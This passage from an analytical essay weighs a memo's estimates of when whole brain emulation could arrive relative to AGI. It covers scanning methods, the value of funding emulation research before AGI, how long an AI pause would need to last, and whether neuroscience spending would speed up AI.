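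Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Some of the skill is tacit and takes years of practice to acquire. New findings could also add work, for example by showing that an accurate model needs labels for hundreds of kinds of molecule instead of a few. If a hypothetical project has 30 steps and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. AI could diagnose a failure quickly, but repeating the failed step might still take months.

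Workshop participants were more hopeful. Rao reports that they thought AI research tools could shorten the work considerably, though costs might rise or fall. Both views can be right, since AI could cut the wait for emulation from 45 years to 20 and emulation would still arrive after advanced machine learning.

### Could a much stronger AI find a better method?

The estimate of a year or more assumes that AI would use faster versions of today's methods. A superintelligence might find better methods, and it could look in at least three areas.

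AI can reduce the number of laboratory experiments but not the time a neuron takes to grow. Simulation might avoid that wait. Simulating the molecules in a synapse now costs far more than an experiment, but AI could reduce both the number of simulations needed and the cost of each. If a few quantities determine how a synapse changes, AI might find a shortcut that makes simulation cheaper than experiment. The memo accepts this possibility but predicts that researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the result.

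Another is to image the brain without cutting it. X-rays can show details smaller than 40 nanometres inside intact pieces of preserved brain. At the 2024 workshop, Logan Collins of Washington University proposed combining X-rays with expansion, and thought this might image a whole human brain within a year of continuous work. Rao puts the cost of building the facility at only $10–20 million. The memo's author is sceptical of X-ray methods because existing demonstrations cover pieces only tens of micrometres across and, at their present speed, would take millions of years to scan a brain. Collins's estimate is for a different method that he was still developing, so it shows what might be possible but is a poor basis for predicting when.

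The most radical possibility is to avoid imaging most of the brain. The memo argues that any method has to extract petabytes of information unique to one person, and that no known channel could do this from a living brain without damaging it. This is a strong argument against painless scanning through the skull, but a weaker one against better ways of scanning preserved tissue. A finished wiring map would take up about 2 petabytes, but today's methods would produce about 500,000 times as much raw image data to get it. Methods that label neurons with DNA barcodes try to read connections directly by sequencing, but they require infecting nearly every neuron in a living brain and have not yet produced a dense map of a brain.

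The author also admits to not trying very hard to think of alternatives. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate for known methods, but an unreliable lower limit for a superintelligence. This uncertainty hardly affects the order of arrival. If only a superintelligence can find the better method, then advanced machine learning has already arrived, and the discovery shortens the wait afterwards.

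### Would early research still help after AGI?

A funder who accepts that emulation will arrive after AGI might still want to shorten the gap. The memo estimates how much $100 million spent before AGI would achieve. It starts with the time that the whole field's pre-AGI research would save after AGI, then credits the funder with a share of that time in proportion to its spending.

| AGI arrives in | Field's other spending by then | Funder's share | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by $100 million |
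|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The typical result of 0.3 months, or about nine days, depends on the assumption that advanced AI would supersede most earlier research. Under that assumption, even 20 years of work costing $3 billion would save only three months. The author's reason is that learning the update rules would be the slowest step, and that people can't get far with it until AI is close to AGI. A mouse map made earlier would help only if the scan had captured the right molecules, which nobody could know without the update rules.

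This argument is convincing for software and theories, which a strong AI could replace in days, but less so for measurements. AI can't make neurons mature faster, so slow experiments are the work worth finishing in advance.

A mouse map alone would still save little time, because AI could scan another mouse while the first neurons were growing. A validated mouse emulation that learns as a real mouse does would save far more, because it could remove most of the first two stages, which take 5 to 16 months in the memo's schedule. Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation might be possible in the 2030s for about $1 billion, so the three-month figure in the last row could easily be too low by a factor of two to five.

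Correcting it changes little for a small funder. If the field saved 5 to 16 months and the funder supplied 3% of the money, the funder's share would be 0.15 to 0.5 months, close to the memo's figure. The correction matters for a government or a very large donor that could pay for the whole mouse project, but only if AGI is at least a decade away, because nobody is likely to have a validated mouse emulation by 2030.

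### How long would a pause have to last?

Without a pause, emulations that arrived a year after AGI would be of little use. The memo estimates that an hour of an emulated expert's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for the same expert alive. The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If nobody trusted the AI, its lower price wouldn't be decisive, but living experts would still be available and cheaper than emulations. The only advantage of emulating an expert would be the ability to copy that person and run the copies at up to about five times human speed.

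Emulation would matter more if governments stopped AI from becoming more powerful because they couldn't make it safe. Trusted emulations could then work on safety, or people might carefully enhance them instead of building a superintelligence from scratch. The second idea is doubtful, according to the memo, because even small chemical changes alter personality and a large increase in intelligence would be a far bigger change.

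The length of the pause needed depends on when it starts. If governments froze AI at its present level, people would have to do most of the remaining research. With a median wait of 45 years and the same spread as before, the chance of a human emulation is about 1% within a ten-year pause and about 9% within a 20-year pause. With Schons's optimistic date, those chances are 9% and 44%. The pause would also have to exempt the AI that traces neurons, or brain mapping would slow down too.

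A pause that started after AGI but before superintelligence could be much shorter, because AI would do the research. This is the case the memo models. It assumes that the pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month, however long it has lasted, and that building an emulation takes T months. The chance that the pause lasts long enough is then e^(−hT). If earlier research saves Δ months, that chance rises by

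e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT), or approximately h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The gain is small when h is very low, because the pause would almost certainly have lasted anyway, and when h is very high, because the pause will end too early either way. It is largest when the pause lasts T months on average (h = 1/T), where it is about Δ/(e × T). For a 12-month build and a saving of 0.3 months, this is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points.

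The table applies the formula to pauses of different lengths. The last column shows a saving of six months, which a validated mouse emulation might provide.

| Average length of pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months | Gain from saving 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points | 12 points |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9 points | 24 points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 points | 9 points |
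| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 points | 2 points |

The memo takes 0.3 percentage points as the typical gain from $100 million, then multiplies it by a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all and a 10% chance of a pause if they are. If emulations would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in that situation, the spending lowers the risk by 0.0003 percentage points overall. Each of these inputs is a guess, and the memo calls the calculation very stylised. Raising the chance of a pause to 50% would make the estimated benefit five times as large.

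The model also overstates emulation's chances, because it stops when the first emulation runs and leaves out the time emulations then need to work. If they need a year, a pause that lasts a year on average has a 14% chance of lasting long enough, while one that lasts five years on average has a 67% chance. Assuming a constant risk of collapse is also unrealistic. A pause set by treaty might be quite safe until a review date and very fragile just afterwards, in which case finishing a few weeks before the review could matter a great deal.

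The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not call for a halt to AI development in general. The memo estimates that building an emulation after AGI would take six months at best and, more realistically, at least a year. In 2023, people still had to do nearly all the research, so a six-month pause would not have brought an emulation within reach.

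A two- or three-year pause, though still very ambitious, would do more for brain-derived alignment. If it began around 2030, researchers could finish testing whether tuning AI on brain recordings makes it safer, and probably finish the experiments on robust vision. Neither test requires a whole brain map.

### Could brain research speed up machine learning instead?

Money for emulation research could make AI more likely to arrive before emulation if it helped AI developers more than emulation researchers. The older form of this worry is that partial knowledge of the brain would lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone could copy a whole brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* puts the dangerous range at anywhere between 5% and 95% of the way to an emulation, and says a typical project that makes progress is likely to stop in that range. Participants at the 2024 workshop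 also listed faster development of unaligned AGI as a risk of research on brain-like AI.

Some companies are already trying to turn brain research into better AI. The Biological Computing Co. studies how living neurons in a dish respond to information and builds mathematical models of those responses, according to Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised $25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026). Its seed round was about seven times the size of Eon's. Investors might well pay more for discoveries that AI companies could use, although two companies are a tiny sample.

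The memo estimates that an extra $100 million for the relevant neuroscience would speed up AI by about 0.8 days, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days. The author guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, so a year of neuroscience speeds up AI by about 11 days. The extra $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, and 7% of 11 days is 0.8 days.

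The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 major ideas in deep learning. Neuroscience directly inspired only two of them: the neural network itself (1958) and convolutional networks, which process images (1989). It had a weak connection to five others and none to the remaining 13, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This is good evidence that AI companies haven't needed neuroscience lately, but weaker evidence about what would happen if their present methods stopped improving.

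The author therefore also considers a rare breakthrough in which neuroscience supplies a missing idea and speeds up AI by five years, and gives it a 20% chance per decade. On that assumption, $100 million would speed up AI by an average of about two and a half days. The money would almost certainly have no effect, but there is roughly a one-in-700 chance that it would speed up AI by five years.

An average for all neuroscience may also understate the risk from the most useful emulation projects. Emulation researchers most need to know how synapses change with experience, and AI developers looking for a better learning method would want to know the same thing. A plain wiring map seems less dangerous, and was the exception made in a reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Funders who share the worry could favour maps of the circuits behind social motives over research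 on how the cortex learns, but that would leave emulation's hardest problem unsolved.

The memo calls a day of AI acceleration essentially negligible, but the expected benefit of funding emulation is also small. The nine days that $100 million might save after AGI matter only if there is a pause and emulations prove useful, which the memo gives a 1% chance. The day lost to faster AI progress would affect nearly every future in which people build advanced AI. If a day were worth the same in both cases, the expected loss would be about nine times the expected gain. A day during a fragile pause might be worth much more than an ordinary one, so this doesn't prove that funding emulation is harmful, but even a small spillover puts the benefit in doubt.
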